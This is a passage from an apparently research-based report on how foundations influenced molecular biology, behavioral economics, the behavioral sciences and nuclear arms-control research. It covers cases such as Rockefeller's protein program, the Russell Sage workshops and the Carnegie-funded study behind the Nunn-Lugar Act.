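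"Colonization" is too strong a word for some of the projects. In the Netherlands the foundation paired a physicist at Utrecht, Leonard Ornstein, with a microbiologist at Delft, Albert Kluyver, to study living cells with precise measurements of light. Kluyver was an active partner rather than a subordinate, and the foundation kept funding the work until 1957. A similar project at Chicago also needed biologists, and the work suffered whenever the physical chemist in charge had none to collaborate with.

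Abir-Am also complained that the policy failed some of the most original theoretical biology of the time. The best-known case is a circle of researchers centered on Cambridge in the 1930s. It included the embryologists Joseph Needham and Conrad Waddington, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the philosopher of biology Joseph Woodger. They wanted an institute to study how physical and chemical processes give an organism its form. The foundation supported several members individually but would not pay for the institute, and the group broke up without one.

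It's hard to say what biology lost. Wrinch's best-known theory, that protein chains fold into closed cages, was wrong, so originality did not guarantee success. One branch of the group did very well, but it was the one with the X-ray equipment. Bernal's student Max Perutz stayed at Cambridge and later won a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of hemoglobin. The group's question about form is close to the questions about embryos and organs that Kay thought biology had neglected. Two critics who disagree about so much both identify the same gap, which is probably the best evidence that the foundation affected which problems the field studied, mainly by leaving some unfunded.

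### The operon as a test

García Deister tested these arguments on one famous result. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how the bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose, a sugar, only when it needs them. One gene makes a repressor, a molecule that keeps a group of neighboring genes switched off. Lactose disables the repressor, and the cell can then use those genes to make the enzymes. Jacob and Monod called such a group of genes an operon.

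Historians have often described the operon as the solution to one of biology's fundamental problems. According to Kay, the foundation was funding research on such problems, including gene regulation. If that is right, the foundation chose good questions, and the operon was one of its successes.

García Deister found that gene regulation hardly existed as a question until Jacob and Monod were close to answering it. Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, and Monod was studying how bacteria start to produce an enzyme. They used different organisms and worked on different floors, but they talked when they met in the corridors. Gene regulation became a problem they could pursue together only after they realized, by 1958, that their two sets of results might be examples of the same thing. Pauling's 1945 plan had not included gene regulation among its big problems.

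The foundation mostly contributed equipment in Paris, especially in the mid-1950s, when Monod took charge of a new department. Scientists traveled constantly between Paris and the United States, taking techniques and materials with them. Caltech's virus researchers strongly influenced Jacob's later experiments. García Deister concludes that Abir-Am was right about the transfer of techniques but didn't go far enough. The foundation did not organize its spending around problems defined in advance.

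This is a good test, but it's only one case, and it's complicated because the foundation was already leaving the field by the mid-1950s and France had its own traditions in biology. Pauling's list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can list a problem that hasn't been formulated yet. A funder could still have made some answers more likely than others by supporting people who looked for molecules. But the case does rule out the simple story in which Weaver's officers saw the important question and paid people to answer it.

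### Who paid for the turn to DNA

The discovery that genes are made of DNA is a harder test for the foundation, because it changed the field's central question. After Weaver retired, Francis Crick sent him a letter reviewing the history of molecular biology. The catalog entry for *Letter from Francis Crick to Warren Weaver* notes that Crick discussed the roles of Oswald Avery, William Astbury and Max Delbrück. Rockefeller money reached all three by very different routes.

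Avery worked at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, which was separate from the foundation, as doc.surf's *Rockefeller University* explains, although some prominent people held posts in both. The institute was funded largely by John D. Rockefeller's founding gifts, so Avery did not depend on Weaver's project grants. He was trying to understand pneumonia and had begun to study the bacterium responsible in 1913, twenty years before Weaver's program started (Rockefeller University, 2000). Hektoen International describes the close ties between the institute's laboratories and its hospital, at a time when many academic biologists wanted to get away from medicine.

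Other researchers had found that harmless pneumonia bacteria could become dangerous, and stay dangerous for generations, if exposed to material from dead bacteria of a dangerous strain. Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty purified that material to find out what caused the change. Enzymes that digest protein did not stop the material from working, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA did. The three researchers published the result in 1944.

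So the finding that undermined the protein program, by helping to show that the foundation had backed the wrong molecule, came from a medical laboratory with its own endowment. The laboratory's former director, Simon Flexner, had opposed Weaver's program. But the foundation had also funded one of the instruments used in the work. Avery's group checked the purity of their material with electrophoresis and an ultracentrifuge, and Weaver had paid Svedberg to develop the ultracentrifuge.

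Blue Skies and Bench Space recounts that the foundation gave Delbrück, a German physicist, a fellowship in 1937, which he used to leave Nazi Germany. He went to Caltech expecting to work on the genetics of fruit flies, but he didn't take to them and found a colleague there who was growing bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Phages are very convenient for studying inheritance because one phage can produce many offspring in about half an hour. The loose network that formed around Delbrück, known as the phage group, supplied many of the ideas and people of postwar molecular biology. The foundation helped him move into biology, but he settled on phages only after he reached Caltech.

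Other funders paid for much of what followed. The Carnegie Institution employed Alfred Hershey, who with Martha Chase showed in 1952 that mainly a phage's DNA, not its protein, enters a bacterium and directs the making of new phages.

The Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA had more mixed funding. CSPO describes the Rockefeller Foundation as its main initial funder, with Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) later paying part of the cost. The MRC had made Perutz's group one of its units in 1947, six years before the double helix paper. That paper acknowledges a fellowship for Watson from the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American polio charity.

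The unit's official subject was protein structure, and Watson and Crick worked on DNA partly against the wishes of the head of the laboratory. But they built models from known chemical dimensions, much as Pauling and Corey had done for proteins with Rockefeller money. Astbury's laboratory had published X-ray photographs of DNA as early as 1938. The move from proteins to DNA therefore did not require a new way of working.

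After the war the foundation was one patron among many. *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (Abir-Am, 2010) describes this change in its full title as a move from "solitary splendor" to a "me too" agenda. The cancer researcher Van Potter argued in 1964 that molecular biology had expanded because polio programs no longer needed their money and support for cancer research was rising. He dated the field's modern era from 1944 at the earliest, and really from 1950. If Potter was right, Weaver's program helped prepare the field, but money from other sources drove its expansion.

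### Instruments, careers and questions

The foundation's influence on methods is the easiest to defend. It paid for physical instruments when few others would, and biologists kept using them after the foundation had left and government agencies with different purposes had taken over. The foundation did not start the move towards experiment. Kay's *Molecules, Cells, and Life* describes an earlier generation of American biologists who had already made the laboratory central to their work. Some of the new methods would also have arrived soon without the foundation. The US government supplied radioactive atoms from its reactors from 1946, so the foundation's grants for tracers may have given biologists access to them about a decade earlier.

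Rockefeller money also strongly influenced careers and networks. Delbrück's move to Caltech is the clearest example, since his group then trained and influenced people who had no Rockefeller grant. The network also outlasted the money. When the French government set up a research agency after 1958, it chose Monod and his colleagues, whom the foundation had helped to equip, to advise on its molecular biology program. Kohler thought Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines, and by that standard Weaver did very well.

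On the whole, the evidence suggests that the foundation had more influence over the field's instruments and careers than over its research questions. Its program favored proteins, but the field turned to DNA. Its grantees' most ambitious plan did not mention gene regulation, which became one of the field's major subjects. The foundation probably helped keep questions about form and development from getting much attention, but those questions were also very hard to answer with the tools of the time, so it's difficult to know how much of the delay was due to the foundation's funding.

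Historians could overturn that reading by comparing how soon laboratories with Rockefeller grants and similar ones without them took up DNA after 1944. If the funded laboratories were several years slower, the foundation had more power over research questions than the famous discoveries suggest. Drafts of applications could also help show whether scientists changed their topics to get the grants, as Flexner worried they would. If many did and then kept the new topics for the rest of their careers, he was right about an effect that a history of prizewinners would miss.

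The claim about instruments could also be wrong. If ultracentrifuges and X-ray methods spread through biology just as quickly in places Weaver's officers never visited, the foundation was paying for something that was already happening, and its lasting effect was mostly on people's careers.

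## Two programs in the social sciences: behavioral economics and Ford's behavioral sciences

After leaving the Rockefeller Foundation, Warren Weaver worked at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The historian Floris Heukelom thinks that Weaver's habit of picking a few scientists and staying with them became a model for Eric Wanner, a later Sloan officer. From 1984 Wanner ran a small program in behavioral economics, which tries to base economic theory on more realistic psychology. The field is now part of mainstream economics. Much of the evidence in *Behavioral economics*, a set of research notes on the field's history, comes from Heukelom's article *A Sense of Mission* (2012).

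In the 1950s the Ford Foundation had spent far more on what it called the behavioral sciences, and its trustees closed that program after six years. But much of what Ford paid for survived, including a research center where behavioral economists later did some of their most important work.

### Thaler's year in Vancouver

Most economists in the 1970s assumed that people choose whatever serves their preferences best. They knew that people make mistakes, but treated the mistakes as random and expected them to cancel out. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky challenged this view with prospect theory, published in the economics journal *Econometrica*. They argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, someone may refuse a coin toss that pays $110 for heads and costs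 $100 for tails, although it is favorable on average. If most people err in the same direction, their mistakes do not cancel out.

Wanner was a psychologist who had edited a book series on cognitive science, with Kahneman and Tversky among his advisers. In a 2011 speech published by the American Academy of Political and Social Science, he said the program began when he read the *Econometrica* article and thought that such errors ought to affect markets. He joined Sloan in 1982 and asked the two psychologists how a foundation could help. Kahneman answered that nobody could "spend a lot of money honestly" on the project. He expected economists to ignore psychologists who tried to influence them, so he advised Wanner to support the few economists who were willing to listen.

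One of those was Richard Thaler. An early grant let him spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver, during which he says behavioral economics "really crystallized" in his mind. Accounts differ on who paid and when. The Russell Sage Foundation, a funder of social science, quotes one report that Sloan paid for the year in 1983, and Kahneman's recollection that Russell Sage did. In Behavioral Scientist's *Remembering Daniel Kahneman*, Thaler dates the visit to 1984–85. Sloan is more likely to have paid, since Wanner did not become president of Russell Sage until 1986.

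But Thaler had already committed himself to the subject. In 1977–78 Kahneman was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), next to Stanford University, and Tversky was visiting Stanford. Thaler arranged a post at a nearby economics institute so that he could meet them. By CASBS's account, he decided that year to go "all in", and the two psychologists finished prospect theory. So the three had met and the central theory was finished several years before Sloan spent anything.

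### What $8.3 million bought

Russell Sage joined the program in 1986 and funded it alone after Sloan stopped in 1989. In its first eight years, the program made 60 research awards, hosted three groups of visiting scholars, and set up working groups on finance, choices over time and economic sociology. By about 2011, Russell Sage had spent $8.3 million on behavioral economics, or roughly $330,000 a year, not counting Sloan's share.

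In 1992 Russell Sage replaced the original program with a cheaper one. Its participants elected the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, whose ten initial members included Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler. Thaler recalls that they began with $100,000 a year and could spend it more or less as they liked. This resembled what funders now call regranting, in which people receive a budget and make grants on their own judgment.

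The members decided to spend the money on bringing in young researchers. From 1994 they taught two-week summer workshops for about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty at a time. They also made small grants to younger scholars. David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who became two of the field's leading economists, attended the workshops. Thaler credits research by former workshop students with largely turning behavioral economics from a "quirky cult activity" into part of the mainstream. Colin Camerer, another founding member, called the foundation's spending the best social-science investment ever made, dollar for dollar.

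Thaler and Camerer organized the first workshop, so they are not neutral judges. The workshops also admitted some of the best graduate students in the world, many of whom would have done well in another branch of economics. Comparing them with applicants who just missed a place would show how much difference the two weeks made. Still, Thaler is quite believable when he makes the more modest claim that the workshops made strong students more likely to consider the field and gave them a network of people to talk to once they had joined it.

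Heukelom and Wanner disagree about what would have happened without the money. Heukelom argues that the program supported work that ordinary research funders would not fund, and that it gave a scattered group a sense of mission. Wanner said in 2011 that the foundation mostly saw where good social scientists were heading and pointed in the same direction, though he was accepting an honor and may have been modest. The hostility of other economists supports Heukelom's view. Wanner recalled that at a conference in Chicago in 1986, finance economists presented papers meant to ridicule the new work out of existence. Under those conditions, a few grants and some friendly colleagues could plausibly have determined whether a young economist stayed with the subject.

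The field outgrew its first funders. Svorenčík and Truc (2022), in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*, report that before 2010 the US National Institutes of Health funded no grants that mentioned a "nudge", the field's term for a small change in how people are offered a choice. By 2019 the agency had awarded $15 million to such projects. Economists in Europe also took up the subject. Americans without European co-authors wrote about 75 percent of the field's articles in the 1980s, but 30 percent by the end of the 2010s. This growth does not prove that the ideas are right. Svorenčík and Truc cite a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

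### Herbert Simon's version

Other people had been calling themselves behavioral economists since the 1940s. George Katona at Michigan surveyed consumers about their attitudes and expectations. Herbert Simon at Carnegie studied how firms make decisions and argued that people have "bounded rationality", meaning they lack the information and mental capacity to find the best option.

Selling a house shows how Simon's approach differed from Kahneman and Tversky's. In standard theory, the seller decides which offer to accept by weighing all the offers that might come later. Kahneman and Tversky kept that calculation as the definition of a rational choice and studied how people depart from it. For instance, a seller might refuse a sensible offer because selling for less than she paid feels like a loss. Simon wanted economists to drop the calculation and find out how sellers actually decide. Perhaps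 they set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, which Simon called satisficing.

Sloan's plan of 1984 covered both approaches. According to Svorenčík and Truc, Kahneman and Tversky's approach had become dominant in the program by 1985. Simon objected in a letter to Wanner in January 1986, saying that the program accepted economists' assumption that models come first and evidence afterwards. He said economists had ignored a considerable body of existing evidence.

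Wanner's own preferences matched the program's direction. He wanted researchers to build a better model of market behavior than the conventional one, and prospect theory was much easier to turn into such a model than a description of how firms muddle through. The older tradition had its own association, which Simon and Thaler both helped to found in 1982. Sloan paid for a conference that the association sponsored, but the association lapsed in 1988, and none of the now well-known members of the Sloan and Russell Sage group took part in its revival in 1992. Svorenčík and Truc describe the Roundtable as both a promoter and a gatekeeper. Heukelom's earlier thesis, *Kahneman and Tversky and the making of behavioral economics* (2009), concludes that behavioral economists kept firmly to Kahneman and Tversky's framework even after they began to claim Simon as an ancestor.

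Money probably did not decide which approach economists adopted, though. The Ford Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research had funded Simon's group, and Simon won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, yet few economists took up his approach. The historian Esther-Mirjam Sent argues that he attacked economics when economists were growing more confident, whereas Kahneman and Tversky arrived when several of the field's main research programs were in trouble. Simon also turned to artificial intelligence and cognitive science, and never built a lasting group of behavioral economists. Wanner's program strengthened the version of behavioral economics that economists were already more likely to accept.

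### Ford gives a field its name

Ford's staff started by looking for an alternative to the name "social science." In a 1950 planning report, the psychologist Donald Marquis warned that people associated the term with social reform and socialism. He wanted a name that sounded more technical. *The Constitution of Behavioralism* (Hauptmann, 2009), drawing on the foundation's archives, reports that Marquis later added that a new label let Ford define its own area instead of accepting the existing ones.

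The foundation then gave universities large grants they had not asked for. The University of California at Berkeley received $300,000 in 1950 but did not begin spending it for eight years, while its social scientists worried that Ford would take it back. Ford's officers complained that some other universities spent the money on ordinary expenses. The universities had a reasonable excuse, since few people on campus knew what "behavioral science" was.

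Bernard Berelson directed the program from 1951 to 1957. Some grants went to individuals, such as the 45 awards of $5,500 each reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Get Ford Grants* (1952). Another grant paid for summer mathematics courses for social scientists, which a planning committee hoped would give the disciplines a common language. The courses required one semester of college mathematics. The largest commitment was $10.35 million to create and endow CASBS, where scholars from different disciplines could spend a year free of teaching.

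Ford's behavioral sciences program made 218 grants to 85 institutions, worth nearly $24 million in all, according to Empire ADC's archive guide, *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966*. Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control*, a critical account, calls this the largest investment in the field by any institution, including the federal government. Historians disagree about how much the government spent, so Hauptmann says more cautiously that Ford was by far the biggest private source of research money for the social sciences.

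### Why the trustees closed it, and what survived

Berelson could only guess why the trustees ended the program in 1957. He thought it might have made enemies by starting its own projects, refusing to give departments money to spend freely, and seeming to have a "line". The Rockefeller Archive Center describes him as frequently at odds with the trustees. He was explaining the closure of his own program, so his reasons are somewhat favorable to it, but they fit the complaints from universities.

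The name "behavioral sciences" outlived Ford's program, as Berelson had predicted. So did CASBS, which had an endowment and stayed independent until it merged with Stanford in 2008. Berelson was disappointed in the center because he had wanted a "seminal spearhead" for the behavioral sciences and felt it had become a retreat for individual scholars. But in an oral history held by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Frank Stanton, who helped run the center, recalled Ford's Rowan Gaither calling it the foundation's most successful venture.

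Berelson gave his verdict in 1972, five years before Thaler visited Kahneman at the center. The center helped the field again in 1997–98, when Thaler, Camerer and three other behavioral economists spent time there together. Camerer thinks they probably finished many of their papers three times as fast because of that year. Ford's officers had paid for the center without planning any of this.

The program also had a lasting effect on political science, although its officers thought the field rather backward and gave most of their money to psychologists and sociologists. In the 1950s and 1960s, many political scientists turned to behavioralism, which meant using surveys and statistics to look for general laws of political behavior and paying less attention to legal and institutional history. Hauptmann's later article, *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science*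 (2012), argues that Ford sped up this change when the approach had few followers in the discipline.

Behavioralism spread partly through hiring. Hauptmann draws on the historian Rebecca Lowen's study of Stanford, where administrators wanted professors who could win outside grants. When the political science department lost its theorist in 1957, the provost began looking for a behavioralist without waiting for the department. The department got its own choices at first, but by the mid-1960s Stanford had hired several prominent behavioralists and denied tenure to two traditional theorists. At Michigan, Marquis said he had used Ford money to save a young behavioral researcher, Samuel Eldersveld, from being fired. Eldersveld later chaired his department.

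Some political scientists had studied political behavior since the 1920s, so Ford did not create behavioralism. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, Russell Sage and federal agencies also supported the approach. Hauptmann's claim that Ford made it spread faster is much more plausible. Marquis and Berelson had hoped for a unified science of behavior, but it never replaced the separate disciplines.

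### Explaining the difference

Here are both programs under the three-part test from the start of the report:

| | Behavioral economics (Sloan and Russell Sage) | Behavioral sciences (Ford) |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder paid for | 60 awards in eight years, then mainly workshops and small grants | 218 grants to 85 institutions, and an endowed center |
| Total | $8.3 million from Russell Sage by about 2011; Sloan's share extra | Nearly $24 million |
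| Other support available | University posts, but little research money | Other foundations and federal agencies |
| What happened afterwards | Economists and governments took up the field | The name, the center and behavioralism in political science survived |

Prices rose about eightfold between the mid-1950s and 2011, so Ford's program was probably more than ten times as large as the behavioral economics program in real terms. Budget size therefore does not explain why behavioral economics became the more coherent field.

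How long each program lasted is a better explanation. Wanner stayed with behavioral economics for more than 25 years, and for most of that time he was president of Russell Sage, the foundation that paid for it. Berelson had no comparable protection from his trustees at Ford. If Russell Sage had closed its program after six years, as Ford closed its own, the program would have ended in 1990, four years before the first summer workshop. Even in 1992, Wanner wrote that the field had mainly shown exceptions to standard theory and offered only a few explanations.

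Behavioral economists could also join an existing discipline. They published in the leading economics journals and competed for jobs in economics departments, so universities paid most of their salaries. Ford was trying to build a field between the disciplines, often in institutes that depended on outside grants. Ford's money had one of its most lasting effects in political science, where existing departments could give behavioralists permanent posts and students to train.

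A shared method made behavioral economics easier to enter. A behavioral economist typically found a pattern that standard theory did not predict, then changed the standard model to fit it. Other economists could follow the argument even if they disliked it. Ford's grantees shared the label "behavioral" and an interest in measurement, but a survey researcher and an anthropologist could both have that label without being able to judge each other's work.

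The network was also small. The Roundtable had few founders, and they taught many of the people who later joined the field. Such a small group can agree on standards quickly, but it can also shut out people such as Simon's followers.

The two programs differed in all four of these ways, so comparing them cannot separate the causes. Comparisons within each case help a little. Simon worked in the same discipline as Thaler, for decades and with foundation money, but he rejected its usual method and built no lasting group. His failure suggests that time and access to a discipline are not enough, although he also faced a more confident profession. In Ford's case, Stanford and Berkeley both received large grants for the same purpose, but Stanford moved much faster because its administrators were keen. Another possible cause is therefore whether anyone inside the university wants what the funder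 offers.

The case for an existing discipline is the strongest of the four, since it helps explain both the rise of behavioral economics and the unplanned success in political science. The case for a small network is the weakest, because Ford's 85 institutions also lacked a common method, and a large group with one might have done just as well.

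## Foundations and nuclear arms control

Research on preventing nuclear war resembles AI alignment more closely than molecular biology or behavioral economics does. It aims to prevent a catastrophe, and companies have little reason to pay for it. The researchers need governments to act on their findings, but those governments also build the weapons and have their own analysts. Governments have far more money, too. The nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), whose figures AFP reported in *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'* (2026). Philanthropists gave the whole field less than $84 million in each year from 2016 to 2021.

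### What the foundations built

In the early 1970s, private foundations began to pay for university research on arms control, which means limiting weapons or making their use less likely, usually by agreement between rivals. From 1973 the Ford Foundation made small annual grants to a Harvard program on science and international affairs. In 1977 Ford promised $4 million for a permanent Center for Science and International Affairs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. Ira Jackson, an associate dean, said in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* that the endowment would free the researchers from "job shop" studies for the government and from relying on annual grants. At a payout of 5 percent, $4 million yields $200,000 a year, enough for some salaries but not for every project. The center still took grants from other foundations for specific studies.

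The Carnegie Corporation of New York says it made nuclear grants through the 1960s and then stopped for some years. It returned to the subject in 1983 under a new president, the psychiatrist David Hamburg. In its *Annual Report 1983*, Hamburg put avoiding nuclear war first among four new programs, which were to share a budget of about $20 million in the next fiscal year.

Hamburg and his program officer, Jane Wales, funded research but also put a lot of effort into meetings. *Case study*, an essay on the people behind the Nunn-Lugar program, describes a group of American and Soviet experts on preventing crises who met twice a year, once in each country. Between meetings, younger scholars traveled back and forth. Carnegie also supported Aspen Institute conferences where members of Congress could talk to specialists on the Soviet Union.

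The MacArthur Foundation entered the field in the same decade. Between December 1984 and December 1989 it made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, the last worth $5 million over five years. Some of its university grants were much smaller. The MacArthur Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Program in Science and Technology for International Security* lists four between 1988 and 1994, totaling $580,000. One helped pay for a course that taught European journalists the technical side of nuclear weapons. MacArthur also funded fellowships in international peace and security through the Social Science Research Council.

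The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which is separate from the Carnegie Corporation, helped establish the Arms Control Association, the field's main membership group. The Endowment housed the association for fourteen years from the early 1970s and covered a substantial part of its running costs, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012).

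### From a grant to the Nunn-Lugar Act

In August 1991 opponents of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held him under house arrest for three days. The coup failed, but it suggested that the Soviet Union might soon break up, and nobody could be sure who would then control its 27,000 nuclear weapons.

Foundations were already paying for research on this problem. John Steinbruner at Brookings, William Perry at Stanford and Ashton Carter at the Harvard center that Ford had endowed were developing an approach they called cooperative security. Under it, the two rivals would work together to secure and reduce their most dangerous weapons, and let each other see what they were doing. Carnegie and MacArthur supported the work. By her own account, Wales gave Carter the grant for a study of where the Soviet weapons were.

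Carter and his colleagues published that study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, in 1991. Carter mainly argued that because people and institutions guard nuclear weapons, technical safeguards may not be enough if the society around them falls apart. The study recommended an American program to help the successor states keep the weapons safe.

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had reached a similar view in a different way. The account in Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) is based on participants' recollections and later histories. Shortly after the coup, Nunn was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, where another participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States should help. With Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, he proposed humanitarian aid and help with securing and destroying weapons. Polls showed that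 Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave the plan little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on November 13.

Six days later, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Carter presented the study, then stayed to draft a new bill with three Senate aides. On November 21 he repeated the briefing over breakfast for 16 senators. On November 25 the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a plan to spend $500 million from the defense budget on controlling and destroying Soviet weapons. The law that President George H. W. Bush signed on December 12 provided $400 million. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

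### What officials would have done anyway

The Carnegie Corporation's 2012 account gives the Harvard study too much credit by claiming that it led to the Nunn-Lugar Act. Nunn was trying to pass something similar before he saw the study, and aides to both senators were already working on their own plan when Carter arrived. Soskis thinks Nunn might have succeeded without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress was about to finish for the year, so missing the chance in November would probably have meant waiting until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up in December 1991.

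Nunn's first proposal failed without Carter's briefing, and a similar one passed with it twelve days later. Comparing the two does not isolate the briefing's effect, because Nunn also had a Republican partner the second time, and the two senators presented the money as spending on American security.

Soviet officials had also been asking for help. Four Soviet visitors came to Washington that autumn, and Sara Kutchesfahani, whose doctoral thesis Soskis draws on, thinks they did more than anyone to convey a sense of crisis. Lugar later gave much of the credit to warnings from Russian leaders. The Commonwealth Club, by contrast, traces the idea to a Harvard and Stanford team that depended mainly on Carnegie. The timing suggests the Soviet warnings were not enough, since Nunn and Aspin's plan failed even after Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, asked a group of senators for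 help in late October.

It is also hard to say what Nunn would have done anyway, because he had been attending Carnegie's meetings for years. He and Lugar sat with Hamburg, Perry and Steinbruner on a small committee on the spread of nuclear weapons. His trip to Moscow came out of an Aspen conference, and both Carnegie and MacArthur had supported Aspen's seminars for legislators. If only the Harvard study had been missing, a similar law would probably have passed some months later. Without the whole decade of grants, Nunn would still have been an expert on the Soviet Union with a capable staff, but he might not have known whom to call.

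The Harvard researchers and Nunn influenced each other. A former member of the center told Kutchesfahani that Carter had not gone to the first meeting to promote any particular program, and that Nunn's interest had made the research faster and more focused.

The foundations also affected what happened after the vote. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for a trip to Russia and Ukraine by four senators, along with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. On their return, Nunn and Lugar got Congress to extend the program to converting defense factories, cleaning up the environment and housing former missile officers. Perry later became secretary of defense, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the program. Wales moved to the White House, according to a biographical note in *Advancing Stability in an Era of Change*. In 2016 Carter, by then secretary of defense, gave Wales one of the first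 awards for the program's founders, according to the Department of War. Carter was not a neutral judge, because Wales had funded him, but few program officers see their grantees take charge of the policy they studied.

Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, an early critique, argued that the program had done little to destroy weapons and had become another Pentagon bureaucracy. By Lugar's count, the program had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles by the end of 2009, which answers much of that criticism. Russia was also cutting its arsenal under treaties, so some of those weapons would have been eliminated without the program.

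The grants probably brought the law forward by several months at a dangerous time and supplied many of the people who made it work. That is a very good return on a few million dollars, but it depended on a crisis that Carnegie could not have planned.

### MacArthur leaves

Other funders left the field before MacArthur did. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, reports that Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the 1990s because they saw few chances for charitable money to change policy. The Hewlett Foundation left more recently because it could not measure enough progress.

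In 2015 MacArthur began to concentrate on a few "big bets", time-limited programs with a midpoint review (Inside Philanthropy, *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). The nuclear program aimed for a stronger and more stable system of nuclear controls by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. An outside evaluation found that grantees had helped keep channels open between governments, but that there was no "line-of-sight" from the foundation's investments to either goal (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges*). In February 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a closing program. That program made 52 grants totaling about $30 million (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*).

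The evaluators were probably right about the goals, which depended on the leaders of a few hostile governments. But Carnegie's program would have failed the same test. In 1988, five years after the program began, Hamburg suggested to Gorbachev that the Cold War could be over by the end of the century, and Nunn thought even that might be a little optimistic. A reviewer that year could not have explained how Carnegie's meetings would lead to a law about securing the weapons of a collapsing Soviet Union.

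A funder who accepts this argument without limit can never close a program, because a crisis might always come next year. A fairer test would be whether officials know the grantees, take their calls and use their work. By that test, keeping communication open between governments counts as an achievement, though a smaller one than MacArthur had hoped for.

MacArthur estimated that it had provided about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues. Other figures suggest a share of about 30 percent. MacArthur gave roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives annual totals averaging about $57 million from 2016 to 2020, based on a database of peace and security grants. The database may count kinds of work that MacArthur left out of its estimate.

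The same totals began to fall before MacArthur stopped. They rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021. Large multi-year grants can make such figures fluctuate, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall of two-thirds in three years.

MacArthur tried to leave the nuclear field carefully, making its last grants in 2022 and letting projects run until 2024. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which had received $2.8 million over six years under a 2018 grant, got a further award that it could spend flexibly, which MacArthur said would give it time to look for other money. Evaluators of MacArthur's nuclear program found that many of the field's core organizations had made progress on their finances, but that the foundation had left at a "sensitive moment", with global risks rising. Grantees were gloomier in Inside Philanthropy's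 *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. MacArthur was closing four programs within a few years, and they thought the nuclear field was struggling most, partly because it had so few funders. The Rockefeller Foundation had been able to leave biology to much richer government agencies, but arms-control groups can't easily turn for money to the governments they criticize.

New funders have replaced some of the money. Toma (2022) estimated that a gap of about $5 million a year would open after 2023, even counting newcomers such as Longview Philanthropy, and argued that large multi-year grants were worth more to the field than small, restricted ones. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge announced a joint fund of $10.2 million over two years, with grants of at least $500,000, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).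 The fund's $5.1 million a year nearly equals Toma's gap, but some of it is unlikely to be extra money, because Carnegie was already a major funder and Toma had already counted Longview. The four funders also choose the grants together, which leaves a rejected applicant with fewer other funders to ask.

In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced another round of grants to twenty organizations (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). The round included an accelerator program for young specialists. The field has survived, but it now depends heavily on Carnegie.

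### Managing the weapons or abolishing them

Some critics think that foundations steered the field toward managing nuclear weapons and away from abolishing them. Carnegie's own documents partly support this charge. In 1983 Hamburg considered two ways to eliminate the danger, an agreement to abolish the weapons and an international body that would hold them all, and wrote that neither was possible "in the foreseeable future". The program therefore largely set abolition aside from the start, and it went on to support researchers who studied crisis management, negotiation and the safe control of arsenals.

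There is also a broader complaint about conformism. *No such thing as a free donation?*, by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, notes that numerous scholars see self-censorship in research on nuclear policy, and examines whether one cause is money from donors with a stake in the existing nuclear order. These donors, however, are mainly weapons contractors and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation. *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, also by Egeland and Pelopidas, proposes making think tanks' funding public as a first step. If contractors and governments are the problem, MacArthur's departure made it worse by removing a large donor that was neither.

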